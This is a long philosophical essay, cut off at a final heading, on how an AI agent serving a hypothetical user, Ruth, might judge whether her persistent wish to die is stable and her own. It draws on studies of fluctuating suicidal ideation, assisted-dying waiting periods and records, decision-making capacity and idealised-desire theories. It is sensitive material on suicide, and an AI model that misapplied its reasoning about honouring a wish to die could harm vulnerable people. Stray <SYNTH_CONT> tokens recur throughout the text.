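Psychologists used to ask people about suicidal thoughts at intervals of months or years, but smartphones now let them ask several times a day. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) used this method with 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients at risk of suicide. For 28 days, the first group's phones prompted them four times a day, at random intervals of four to eight hours, to rate how much they wanted to die by suicide, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge.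 The inpatients answered the same questions during their stay.

In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely that person's own ratings usually varied. Nearly everyone had at least one change of this size, but for someone whose ratings vary little, such a change can be small in absolute terms. It is more informative that about half the variation in the first group, and a third in the second, came from changes within individuals rather than differences between people.

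Hopelessness and loneliness also rose and fell over a few hours, and tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were. But once the researchers accounted for how suicidal a person already was, neither feeling predicted how suicidal that person would be at the next prompt. An agent that knew Ruth felt hopeless at noon would have little basis for predicting whether her wish would be stronger or weaker by evening.

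Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, asked how long periods of intense suicidal thinking last. They followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week, and collected 20,255 responses over 42 days. Participants received five prompts a day, and sometimes an additional one every ten minutes for an hour. Elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intention to act usually subsided sooner than the desire to die.

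How often people were asked made a large difference to the estimate. From the ordinary prompts alone, the researchers' model estimated that a severe period of desire lasted 9.5 hours. With the ten-minute prompts, the estimate fell to 1.4 hours. If an agent asks Ruth every morning and gets the same answer, it may conclude that her wish is steady when it has come and gone several times since the day before.

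Other studies have also found that suicidal thoughts vary a great deal. Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Miss the Moment*, reviewed 45 articles on 23 studies that used this kind of repeated measurement. Hallensleben and colleagues found that changes within individuals accounted for 25% of the variation in passive suicidal thoughts (roughly, thoughts of being dead) and 36% in active ones (thoughts of ending one's life), according to *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* (2020).

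These studies have gaps that could matter for someone like Ruth. Kleiman and colleagues recruited their first group from online forums, and its members were mostly women, with an average age of 23. Participants in both groups answered just over 60% of the prompts, and they may have ignored their phones in their worst hours. People who die by suicide also stop answering, and they may have had stronger or steadier wishes than those who lived to report that theirs had passed. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the survivors' experience applies to those who died.

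A wish to die that comes and goes is also no less dangerous than a constant one. *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation* (2024) describes evidence linking greater variability to a history of suicide attempts, and some researchers think variability may be a sign of higher risk. An agent that is with Ruth when her wish is strongest should stay in contact and help her reach a crisis line or someone she trusts. It has good reason to expect the intensity to fall within hours, but it should not leave her alone until it does.

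### Wishes that last for years

The same people can have suicidal thoughts for a very long time. Participants in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues reported a median of 1,825 days with such thoughts over their lives, equivalent to five years. Yet 59 of the 105 most often answered "not at all" when asked how much they wanted to die.

It is hard to say whether such a person has one wish that has lasted for years or many wishes that last a few hours each, and the stability-adjusted theory's result depends on the answer. With the formula above, a single wish that lasts ten years with an average strength of 2 scores 7.1, while a separate wish of strength 8 that lasts two hours scores only 0.3. She would have many of these short wishes, but she could die during only one of them. Mariqueo-Russell's remarks about forgotten desires suggest that a wish can continue while a person isn't aware of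 it. But someone who honestly reports no wish to die, when asked directly, hasn't just forgotten it.

Studies of longer periods find that suicidal thoughts both persist and change. Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2023), in *A Proof of Concept Study on Individual Trends in Suicidal Ideation*, report that a third of people with suicidal thoughts still have them after two years. *Prevalence, Onset, and Course of Suicidal Behavior Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (2019) covers 130 young Germans who had had suicidal thoughts, for a median of two years and for more than a year in 66% of cases. But three in four described more than one episode, which suggests recurring thoughts rather than a constant wish.

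*Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* (2025) covers fourteen patients who filled in 3,253 mood surveys over an average of about eleven months. They reported suicidal thoughts in 521 of the surveys, about one in six, but how often they did so varied greatly from month to month. Fourteen people are too few to show what is typical, and all of them had a serious illness. Still, a study that followed one of these patients for only a month could have given a misleading picture of the year.

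The best evidence about people who want to die without being severely ill comes from the Netherlands, where politicians and the public have long debated whether older people who consider their lives "completed" should be able to get help to die. Hartog, Zomers and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish*, surveyed 21,294 people aged 55 or over and found that 267 (1.25%) had wanted to die for at least about a year and were not severely ill. Of these, 63% had wanted to die for a few years and 19% for their whole lives.

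The duration of a wish to die is not enough to justify honouring it. Of the 267 people with a lasting wish, 49% also said that they found life worthwhile at that moment, and about 70% described their wish as one for a natural death. Only 36, or 0.17% of everyone surveyed, had what the researchers classed as an active death wish and also wanted to end their lives, by themselves or with help. An agent that took "I have wanted to die for years" as a request for help to die would have misunderstood most of the 267.

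Four in five of them were younger than 75, about half lived alone, and many had considerable health problems, so they also didn't match the usual picture of healthy people looking back on a long life. The researchers excluded people with signs of severe depression but kept those with milder signs. They measured duration by asking each person once how long the wish had lasted. A person who feels desperate on the day may remember having always felt that way, and the researchers acknowledge that mood may have affected the answers.

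*Questioning the value of present life* (2023) reports interviews with older people who had twice said during recruitment that they wished to die. In the interviews, all of them said they did not wish to die. They still described a quiet natural death as ideal, so their wish may have been weaker or less definite than their earlier answers suggested.

Some wishes to die do seem to last. *Persons suffering from severe and persistent mental illness* (2025) studied people using Reakiro, a Belgian service for those with long-term mental illness who want to die. Most said that their wish to live or die had not changed, although 5.6% had no current wish to die. Many had been in psychiatric care for years, some for decades. But a wish can last simply because the illness behind it lasts, and its duration then doesn't show whether the person would still want to die if her suffering eased. Whether a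 wish formed during depression can really be her own is a separate question.

### Wanting to live and wanting to die

People can want to live and want to die at the same time. *I live my own life*, a 2026 study of nursing-home residents with an average age of 88, asked them to rate the two wishes separately. Residents with a stronger will to live usually had a weaker wish to die (correlation −0.58), but each rating accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other. Eleven of the 117 residents had moderate to high scores on both.

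According to *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* (2024), ambivalence accompanies the whole suicidal process, though not everyone experiences it in the same way or all the time. Therapists can use this ambivalence to encourage a person to put off any decision and begin treatment.

An agent that subtracted a person's wish to die from her will to live would lose important information. Suppose one person rates her will to live at 8 and her wish to die at 7, while another rates them at 2 and 1. The difference is 1 for both, but the first person strongly wants both to live and to die, while the second hardly cares either way. They would need quite different help.

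Acting on whichever wish is stronger at the moment would be much worse. Suppose Ruth's wish to die is the stronger one on only one day in a hundred, independently of other days. An agent that acted on the stronger wish each day would have a 97% chance of bringing about her death within a year, even though her wish to live had been stronger on every previous day. The risk accumulates because the agent chooses again each day she is alive and can't reverse her death.

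An agent should therefore consider the two wishes separately and find out what each is about. *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances* (2022) recommends a similar approach for clinicians, who can ask a patient to rate her wish to live and her wish to die from 1 to 10, discuss her reasons for each, and repeat the ratings over time. These reasons often need not conflict. If Ruth wants to die because of her pain and to live because of her sister's children, relieving the pain serves both desires.

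### Waiting periods

Many assisted-dying laws require a wait between a request and the death. The wait can test whether the wish lasts, since a brief impulse should pass in that time. Oregon's law, in force since 1997, requires at least fifteen days between a patient's first and second spoken requests, though since 2020 the state has exempted patients whom doctors expect to die sooner. Belgium requires at least a month between the written request and the death if the patient is not expected to die soon. Since 2021, Canada has required at least ninety days for assessing someone whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, unless the person is about to lose the capacity to consent.

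Legislators have tended to require less waiting from people close to death. Canada abolished a ten-day wait for them in 2021, and California cut its wait from fifteen days to 48 hours in 2022. This makes sense, because a terminally ill patient may die or lose decision-making capacity before a long wait ends, and may suffer throughout it. Someone who could live for decades has far more to lose if a passing wish is mistaken for a lasting one.

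A fifteen-day wait should screen out a single crisis, because an intense period usually lasts one to three hours. It does less to screen out a wish that keeps returning. Suppose a person's wish is strong on three days in ten, and each day is independent of the others. If a doctor asked her on two days chosen at random, the wish would be strong on both 9% of the time. But a patient normally decides when to make a request, and she is more likely to make it on a day when the wish is strong, so two requests fifteen days apart may show only that it was strong on those two days.

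Ruth chose the three occasions on which she told her agent that she wants to be dead, and the agent has very little information about the days between them. It could test the wish better by choosing the days itself. If it asked on five days picked at random, the wish would be strong on all five only about once in 400 times. Asking repeatedly need not put her at risk, since Hartog and colleagues cite research showing that asking people about suicidality does not increase it.

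Even a perfect test of how long a wish lasts could not show whether the wish is settled or persists because of an illness or a problem that nobody has tried to solve. Canada's ninety days are for assessment as well as reflection. During them, practitioners must tell the person about ways to relieve her suffering, such as counselling, disability support and palliative care, and offer her consultations with the people who provide them. If she spends the ninety days waiting for an appointment, her wish will probably last, but that will be almost no evidence of what she would want with proper help.

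## Whether the person endorses the wish

A person can live with a wish to die for years and hate having it. Ruth has thought about her wish and stands by it. Suppose she has a neighbour, Daniel, who wants to die as strongly and as often as she does but dreads the wish. He believes his life is worth living, and has asked his sister to stay with him whenever the wish returns.

The simple desire theory treats the two wishes alike because it counts only how strong a desire is. But an agent that aims to give people what they truly value has to distinguish them somehow.

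### What makes a want one's own

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that persons are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants to stop taking it, and who wants to act on the desire to stop. When he takes the drug, he acts against his own will, even though he is doing something he wants. A willing addict craves the drug just as much but is glad that the craving moves him.

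Daniel resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He wishes to die but doesn't want that wish to decide what happens, so an agent that acted on it would be acting against him. Ruth does want her wish to decide what happens, so on Frankfurt's account it is her own.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. If Ruth's wish needs her endorsement before it can count as hers, the endorsement may need endorsing too, and it is not clear where this should stop. Watson instead distinguished wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face without thinking there is anything good about it. He values what he would describe, when calm and not deceiving himself, as part of a good and defensible life.

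Daniel's wish does not come from his values, but Ruth's does if she calmly judges that death would be better than any life open to her. Watson's distinction also fits the patient who asks to die purely out of duty, because she values her death without really wanting it.

David Lewis held in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. Daniel wants to die but does not want to want it, so on this view he does not value death. Ruth is a harder case for Lewis. She may well wish she did not want to die, because she would then presumably have a life she could bear. Taken literally, Lewis's formula then implies that she does not value death either, although she stands by her wish to die. Parfit's person in great pain was in a similar position, since he would rather not have the desire for the pain to stop. Someone who accepts Lewis's view could ask instead what Ruth wants to want given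 her life as it is.

An agent should therefore be careful how it words the question. If it asks Ruth whether she would prefer not to feel this way and she says yes, it has learned that she would welcome a change that made the wish go away, but not that she is fighting the wish.

Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people make plans, which let them continue tomorrow what they began today. Some of these plans are policies about their own desires. A man with a bad temper may have a policy of never treating his wish for revenge as a reason to act. Bratman argues that such policies determine where a person stands because they organize her life over time, which a single desire cannot do.

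Daniel's policy is to give his wish no weight and to call his sister. If Ruth has long treated her wish as a reason when deciding what to take on, the wish is her own on Bratman's account. But if she has also promised her sister's children a trip next summer and is saving for it, her plans conflict, and an agent that keeps her diary could notice this and ask her about it. The agent should not take the trip as proof that she is safe, since people at serious risk can also have plans for next summer.

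### When depression produces the endorsement

None of these accounts supports acting on Daniel's wish. They seem to support Ruth's claim that her wish is her own, but only because it fits her other attitudes, which depression can also shape.

A depressed woman may believe that she deserves to die and therefore want her wish to determine what she does. Her calm judgement about what makes a life good may leave out everything she can no longer enjoy. If she cannot imagine next year, she will make no plans for it. In such cases, the illness has produced both the wish and the attitude that is supposed to show she endorses it.

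Frankfurt later added that a person must be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no urge to change it. Bratman objected that exhaustion or depression can also leave someone with no urge to change anything.

Some invented figures show how little agreement between the levels may prove. Suppose we think it equally likely that a wish comes from illness or from considered judgement. Suppose too that 90% of people whose wish is considered endorse it, and that 60% of people whose wish comes from illness endorse it as well. Learning that someone endorses her wish then raises the probability that it is considered only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If illness produced endorsement in only 10% of cases, the probability would rise to 90%. So the value of Ruth's endorsement as evidence depends on how often illness produces endorsement, which nobody knows precisely. (The figures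 cannot be used to judge any real person's wish.)

With the first set of figures, learning that someone fights their own wish lowers the probability that the wish is a considered one to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. Daniel's struggle is therefore a better reason for an agent to hold back than Ruth's endorsement is for it to go ahead.

An agent might look for evidence from before the illness. Tully (2018), in *Parsing the Blues*, treats a conflict between a patient's request and her long-standing commitments as a sign that the request may not really be hers. He borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's example of a depressed man who stays in bed all day. We do not call the man lazy, because staying in bed goes against what he cares about. Ruth's agent has worked for her for some years and may know a good deal about what she used to care about.

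But bereavement, religious conversion and parenthood can also change what someone values, so the agent cannot treat every such change as a symptom of illness. The comparison is also impossible for someone who has been depressed since childhood.

Even with good evidence of a person's earlier values, those deciding for her may decline to use it. In the United States, people who decide for an adult without capacity increasingly try to choose as she would have chosen. *Trial by Triad* (2022) describes a broad exception for patients who lack capacity because of depression. Decision-makers generally do not honour those patients' earlier wishes to refuse life-preserving care or to seek assisted dying.

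### When depression takes other desires away

Ruth may endorse her wish simply because she no longer feels any desire that conflicts with it. It then matters whether depression has destroyed her other desires or only hidden them.

Tully argues that depression can destroy a person's desires. Anhedonia is the psychiatric term for losing interest or pleasure in nearly everything. A person may lose the motivation to do things she used to enjoy, or stop enjoying them, and each loss can worsen the other. If seeing friends no longer gives her pleasure, she looks forward to it less and may eventually stop wanting to see them at all. Tully takes an extreme case from the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who described prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks and no longer responded to threats or punishment. If they had stopped wanting anything, as Tully thinks, a desire theorist has to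 deny that freeing them would be good for them.

Frankfurt's second-order desires might explain why someone who has lost every ordinary desire is badly off, since that person could still want those desires back. Tully replies that an animal could fall into the same state after mistreatment and would be badly off too, although it presumably has no desires about its desires.

Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, holds that depression masks desires without removing them. On this view a desire can be a disposition to act or feel in certain ways, which a person can keep even while her illness prevents it from showing. Yu adds that the problem for the desire theory arises only if the person has no feelings at all, and thinks this weakens the objection. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* offers a related defence, on which severely depressed people still have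 desires but lack the motivation to fulfil them, so the desires are frustrated. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a philosopher who has had depression finds it baffling that anyone thinks severely depressed people want nothing.

Most of a person's desires usually come back when she recovers, which is some evidence for masking. Tully answers that many do not come back, and that recovery is slow enough for people to rebuild some of them from scratch. He also doubts that satisfying a masked desire does any good. If depression has taken away his taste for lasagne and a friend cooks it for him, he gets no pleasure from it and sees no benefit.

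The lasagne example seems weaker than Frankl's. A dinner is a small thing, and his not enjoying it may be the only reason we think it does him no good. It would be harder to say that a depressed mother loses nothing if her child is taken from her at a time when she feels nothing for him.

Someone with no desires at all would not ask to die, so Ruth cannot be in quite the state Tully describes. But she could have lost most of the desires that would normally compete with her wish, or still have them in masked form. If Yu is right, a masked desire to see her sister's children grow up still counts, even though she honestly says she no longer cares. If Tully is right, that desire may be gone, but treatment might restore it or help her form others. Either way, the agent should not conclude from her indifference today that she has nothing to live for.

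### Decision-making capacity

Doctors usually assess whether a patient has decision-making capacity, the clinical and legal standard for being able to make a particular decision. They do not usually try to settle whether her wish is her own. The most influential test of capacity, by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, has four parts.

The patient must understand the relevant information, for instance that a treatment helps six people in ten. She must also appreciate that it applies to her. A depressed patient might repeat the figure correctly and still be certain that she is too worthless for the treatment ever to help her. A patient must also be able to reason by comparing her options and their consequences, and to express a choice.

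A diagnosis of depression does not settle whether someone passes the test. Tully cites a 2013 review of 17 studies in which about 3% to 31% of depressed patients lacked capacity. The most common problem was with appreciation. Tully thinks a therapist can often correct the narrowed thinking that Shneidman warned about, and he would expect a patient to go through that process before a doctor relied on her request.

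The test largely leaves out what the patient cares about, so that doctors cannot overrule people whose values they do not share. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may fully understand that she could die. If doctors could declare her incapable merely because they thought her choice unwise, the right to refuse treatment would mean very little.

So passing the test does not show that a choice is sensible, or that the values behind it are the person's own. *The concept of rational suicide* (1986) notes that defenders of rational suicide tend to equate a rational act with a competent decision. The two are different, since a competent person can choose badly.

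### Values produced by illness

In *Competence to refuse treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2003), Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten girls and young women with the disorder, aged 13 to 21. Most did well on a standard version of the capacity test. They understood their illness and its risks and could reason about treatment. But some of them cared more about being thin than about staying alive, which the test can miss.

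On Watson's account, a patient who sincerely puts thinness above everything else has made it her value. Tan, Hope and Stewart call such values pathological, meaning that they come from the disorder and not from the person. They argue that these values can impair someone's ability to decide about treatment even if she understands and reasons well. Their argument is a reason to ask where the value came from.

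The same reasoning could apply to Ruth. If depression has led her to value death, an agent might treat that value as part of her illness, even if she defends it calmly and well.

Critics object that this would let doctors dismiss any value they dislike. A doctor who finds a value strange may take it as a sign of illness, then use the illness as a reason to ignore the value. The worry has some basis, since American psychiatrists officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a similar bias in how people judge someone's true self. We tend to see a desire for heroin as foreign to the person because we already think heroin is bad. To find out what a person's second-order desires contribute to that judgment, we need a neutral case, such as a student torn between two subjects. Most people think a wish to die is bad, so they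 may be too ready to conclude that it is not really the person's own.

An illness can also change a person's values without giving us a reason to dismiss the new ones. After a serious cancer, for example, someone may care less about money and more about her friends.

Tan's idea can survive these objections if we limit it. Doctors should be able to diagnose the disorder from signs other than the value in question, such as changes in sleep, appetite and concentration. They should also have evidence that the value arrived with the illness and weakens when the illness does. It helps if the patient rejected the value during earlier periods of good health. With these limits, the idea would not apply to the woman with cancer, whose values outlast her tumour and who is glad to have them, or to someone whose only symptom was an unpopular opinion.

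But the conditions are least useful in the hardest cases. If Ruth had been depressed for decades without a break, nobody could know which of her values would weaken if she got better. Asking what she would want if she were well and fully informed raises separate difficulties.

### What the records of assisted dying show

Belgium and the Netherlands allow assisted dying for people whose suffering comes from a psychiatric disorder, and doctors there have to decide whether to rely on such a request. Dutch law requires that the request be voluntary and well considered, that the suffering be unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that there be no reasonable alternative.

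Kim, De Vries and Peteet (2016), in *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands*, reviewed the official summaries of 66 such deaths between 2011 and 2014. Depression was the main psychiatric problem in 55% of the cases. About half the patients had personality disorders or similar difficulties, and the summaries described 56% of them as lonely or socially isolated. Most had received a lot of treatment, but 56% had refused at least some, usually because they had no motivation for it, feared harm or doubted it would work.

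Doctors disagreed in 16 of the 66 cases, with at least one doubting that the patient met the legal criteria. Eight of these disagreements were about the patient's competence and 13 were about whether further treatment was futile, with some about both. Most were still unresolved when the assisted death went ahead. In seven cases no independent psychiatrist had given an opinion. The official review committees found fault with only one of the 66 cases.

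*Capacity Evaluations of Psychiatric Patients Requesting Assisted Death in the Netherlands* (Doernberg, Peteet and Kim, 2016) examined how doctors had assessed capacity in the 66 cases. In 36 of them, the reports gave only an overall judgement and did not mention the abilities that make up the test. The doctors may have assessed more than they recorded, but the reports do not show how they separated the illness from the person's own values.

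One of the patients was a widow in her seventies whose husband had died a year before. The couple had decided years earlier that they would not live without each other. A consultant reported that she did not feel depressed at all. She ate and slept well, followed the news and kept up her activities. She seems to pass all four philosophical tests, especially Bratman's, since her wish belonged to a plan she had held for years. But she made the plan before she knew what life as a widow would be like, and one year may not have been long enough to find out, so her wish could be plainly her own and still rest on a mistaken forecast.

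All 66 patients died, so their records cannot show what usually happens after a request. Doctors had previously refused 21 of them. In three cases the same doctor later agreed, and the other 18 patients found a new doctor, usually through a clinic funded by a right-to-die organisation.

Thienpont, Verhofstadt and colleagues (2015), in *Euthanasia requests, procedures and outcomes for 100 Belgian patients*, followed 100 people who asked one Belgian psychiatrist for assisted dying between 2007 and 2011. Doctors accepted 48 of the requests, and 35 of those patients had an assisted death. Another 38 patients withdrew their requests before a decision. The rest were still waiting for a decision or had died in other ways, so few if any requests ended in a final refusal.

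After doctors had accepted their requests, eight patients postponed or cancelled the procedure because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Including the 38 who withdrew, 46 of the 100 patients held back after asking to die. There is no reason to think they were insincere when they asked. However, six of the 100 died by suicide during the study, so an agent should not assume that someone will be safe because she has withdrawn her request or is waiting for an answer. All the patients came to a single psychiatrist, and those who go to other doctors may differ.

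In the Netherlands, the number of these deaths rose from none in 2008 to 83 in 2017, about 1% of all assisted deaths that year, according to *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in patients suffering from psychiatric disorders*. The Dutch review committees' annual report for 2024 gives 219, or about 2% of the total. Belgium had 57 in 2018 and 2019 combined, according to *Media coverage of Belgium’s first criminal case concerning euthanasia for psychiatric patients*.

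Canada has twice delayed a similar change. When it extended assisted dying in 2021 to people who are not close to death, it temporarily excluded those whose only medical condition is a mental illness. Parliament planned to end the exclusion in March 2023, then postponed this by a year. In February 2024 it postponed the change again, to 17 March 2027, because many provinces said their health systems were not ready.

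### Whether a depressed person's request can be reliable

Tully defends assisted dying for some people with depression in *Parsing the Blues* and again in *Depression and Physician-Aid-in-Dying* (2022). He argues that if assisted dying is sometimes permissible for a patient with cancer, it is sometimes permissible for a patient with depression who is suffering severely, has a very poor prognosis and is competent to decide. Nicolini, Gastmans and Kim, in *Parity Arguments for ‘Physician Aid-in-Dying’ (PAD) for Psychiatric Disorders*, call this kind of comparison the most popular argument for extending the practice to mental illness. They also discuss a conflict it creates with involuntary commitment, since the same wish to die could lead one psychiatrist to detain a patient and another to help her die.

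Tully's conditions are strict. The depression must have lasted for years without significant remission. Several kinds of drug, psychological therapy and electroconvulsive therapy must all have failed, and doctors must have ruled out physical causes such as thyroid disease. He would also exclude anyone whose wish rests on a delusion, such as the belief that she is the worst person in the world.

Tully replies to the worry about endorsement with the case of Laura, a physically healthy 24-year-old Belgian woman. Doctors approved her request for euthanasia in 2015. She had been depressed since childhood and no treatment had worked. Tully suggests that her real preference is to die *if* her life has lost all value. She might keep that preference after a recovery, so he sees no reason to call it a product of her illness. Although depression makes people pessimistic, he thinks she was right to expect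 a bleak future.

The conditional preference may well be authentic, but it supports her request only if her life has lost all value and will not regain it. Laura had to judge this while depressed, and depression is likely to distort that judgement. Tully can answer that years of failed treatment are evidence that does not depend on her mood. This is a good answer if doctors can predict who will not recover. In one long-term study he cites, about 6% of patients had still not recovered 15 years after their first diagnosis. Such people exist, but a doctor cannot tell from this figure whether a woman of 24 will be one of them. In the Dutch cases, doctors disagreed most often about whether treatment was futile.

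A more direct approach is to treat the depression and see whether the wish remains. Kim (2022) considers using new, fast-acting treatments to clarify whether depression is driving a request for assisted dying. Ordinary antidepressants take weeks, which a dying patient may not have. If Ruth's mood lifted and she no longer wanted to die, she and her agent would have learned something that questioning could not have shown them. If she still wanted to die, they would have better evidence that the wish was hers, though a few days of relief may be too brief for old interests to return. If the treatment did not improve her mood, they would still not know whether her wish came from the depression.

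## What a fully informed self would want

Treating Ruth's depression and then asking her again may take months, or may not work. Her agent could instead try to work out what she would want if she knew all the facts and reasoned well, and be guided by that. Philosophers call such a want an idealised desire, and many define a person's good in terms of it. Loeb (1995) traces these theories to two intuitions. The first is that nothing is good for a person unless it has some connection with what motivates her. The second is that her motives improve as she learns more, so we should look to the ones she would have if she fully understood the facts.

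### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

Brandt's version, from his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, tests desires a person already has. The person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, at times when they could affect what she wants, and nobody tries to influence her. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is irrational if it would fade during the process, and rational otherwise. A man who dreads all dogs because one bit him in childhood might lose the aversion by dwelling on the harmless dogs he has met since.

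But a desire can fail this test without being mistaken. Someone who vividly imagines food being digested may lose his appetite, though there was nothing wrong with wanting dinner. The test is also hypothetical, so an agent should not carry it out on Ruth by getting her to picture bad futures repeatedly, which could deepen her despair.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want *himself to want* if he were fully and vividly informed about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

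Asking what a fully informed person would want for himself gives the wrong answer, as Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) explain in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If you want to see a film, it is worth looking up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you already knows and has no desire to look. Similarly, a fully informed Ruth would not need a second medical opinion, but she might very much want the actual Ruth to get one.

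### Brandt on the decision to die

Brandt argues in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* that a decision to die can be rational. He treats it as a choice among possible futures and asks which one the person would choose if she made the best use of the available information and took all her desires into account. These include desires she will have later, because he thinks tomorrow's preferences count as much as today's. Ruth's present wish is therefore only part of what she has to consider.

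Depression also makes it hard for a person to remember what she used to enjoy, so little in the future seems worth having. Even people who aren't depressed tend to give distant events too little weight. Ruth could correct for some of this by relying on what she knew about herself before she became ill, and her agent could remind her of it.

Brandt thought a decision to die could be rational for someone who is terminally ill, though he pointed out that few terminally ill people die by suicide. He thought many suicides that look rational, such as those that follow a loss of wealth or status, are shortsighted. He also thought that other people may be justified in intervening when the decision is clearly irrational, and that they have an obligation to help when it is rational, though this obligation is a further claim about what others owe the person.

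### How people judge lives they have not lived

A person who reasons well can still be wrong about what an unfamiliar life would be like. For example, they might mistakenly assume that everyone with locked-in syndrome is miserable. The syndrome leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many of them communicate by moving their eyes.

In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of the French association for people with locked-in syndrome. They invited 168 people, of whom 91 (54%) replied, and excluded 26 replies with incomplete answers about quality of life. The remaining 65 people rated their well-being on a scale from −5, their worst period ever, to +5, their best period before the syndrome. Of these, 47 (72%) said they were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 said they were unhappy, with a median rating of −4. People who had lived with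 the syndrome for longer tended to be happier. About 7% wished for euthanasia, while 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

The 72% may be too high, because unhappy people may have been less likely to join the association or reply. If everyone left out of the analysis was unhappy, only 28% of those invited were happy. Even then, dozens of people would be happy with lives that most of us would expect to be unbearable. The researchers recommended telling recently affected patients who want to die that they have a high chance of regaining a happy life.

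Emily Rubin and colleagues (2016) asked 180 seriously ill patients in an American hospital to compare various states with death. More than half rated each of these states as equal to or worse than death: incontinence, needing a breathing machine to live, and being unable to get out of bed. Many people live for years with incontinence and value their lives. Some of the patients may have experienced these states themselves, but the others were predicting what they would be like.

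Neither study followed the same people from prediction to experience, so neither shows directly that people changed their minds. Someone could also argue that the locked-in patients had lowered their standards rather than discovered that their lives were good. But if they can still enjoy company and conversation, they have kept some of what they valued before, and their satisfaction is hard to dismiss.

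A fully informed Ruth would know all this. If she wants to die because of a recent disability or loss, her agent should help her hear from people who have lived with the same thing for years, including those who are unhappy. They can tell her how such lives go on average, but they can't predict how hers will go.

### Why an adviser should have authority

Connie Rosati, who named the informed self in theories like Railton's the "Ideal Advisor", doubts that such an adviser could speak for the person (Rosati 1995). According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, she starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To understand every life open to the person, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, a man without empathy who constantly points out his friends' faults can't fully grasp how this hurts them. His adviser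 has to share the friends' feelings to understand it, and may want him to stop. But the man has no more reason to care about what his adviser wants than someone who hates chocolate has to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of himself would choose.

Ruth could say the same about an adviser who has recovered from everything that troubles her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* partly supports her, since it holds that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, tries to answer Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivation. If Ruth has always wanted to be someone who faces facts, an adviser who knows more of them is closer to what she wants to be.

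Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. You can compare two flavours of ice cream without becoming a different person, but a life of sympathy requires a different character from a life of resolute insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would be too changeable to have a character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything, and that we could instead ask what a person would want if she knew all she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

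This modest standard seems better for Ruth, since she could recognise a calmer and better-informed version of herself. An agent can also help her meet it by waiting for a good day and making sure she has the facts. But a person with a long illness may have few days free of distress.

David Velleman raised a different problem in a 1988 paper on Brandt. We can represent the same facts in words, pictures or numbers, and each may move us differently. Ruth may feel hopeful if she learns that six people in ten recover with a treatment, but feel that the treatment is pointless if she learns that four in ten do not. Brandt requires the facts to be vivid, but this doesn't tell us which vivid presentation is the right one. The order in which she learns the facts could also matter.

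An agent can reduce this problem by presenting the facts to Ruth in several ways and checking whether her answer changes. If it does, the agent has not found out what an informed Ruth would want, and it should not pick the presentation that gives the answer it prefers. If her answer stays the same, the agent has less reason to worry, though no one could try every presentation.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. A person's outlook changes, so an informed Ruth at thirty may give different advice from an informed Ruth at sixty, and it is not clear whose advice settles what is good for her. Sobel also thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one may make it impossible to experience another without bias. The adviser might therefore have to live each life, forget it before the next, and remember them all at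 the end. But the shock of remembering could distort its judgement or even drive it mad. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations the theory removes are part of why we value things as we do.

Sobel's objections matter most if the adviser's verdict *makes* something good for Ruth. *On the limits of idealized values* defines this view as holding that a thing is valuable relative to a person if, only if and *because* she would have certain attitudes to it after idealisation. Without the "because", her informed attitudes could be evidence of what is good for her, and evidence can be useful even when it is incomplete. *Against Utilitarianism*, which discusses Sobel's paper, suggests asking what would change an informed person's desires, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge or autonomy, and then consulting those things directly. Ruth's agent could do this without imagining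 an adviser, by asking how much of each she has now and how much she could have.

### Whether anyone can compare death with a future

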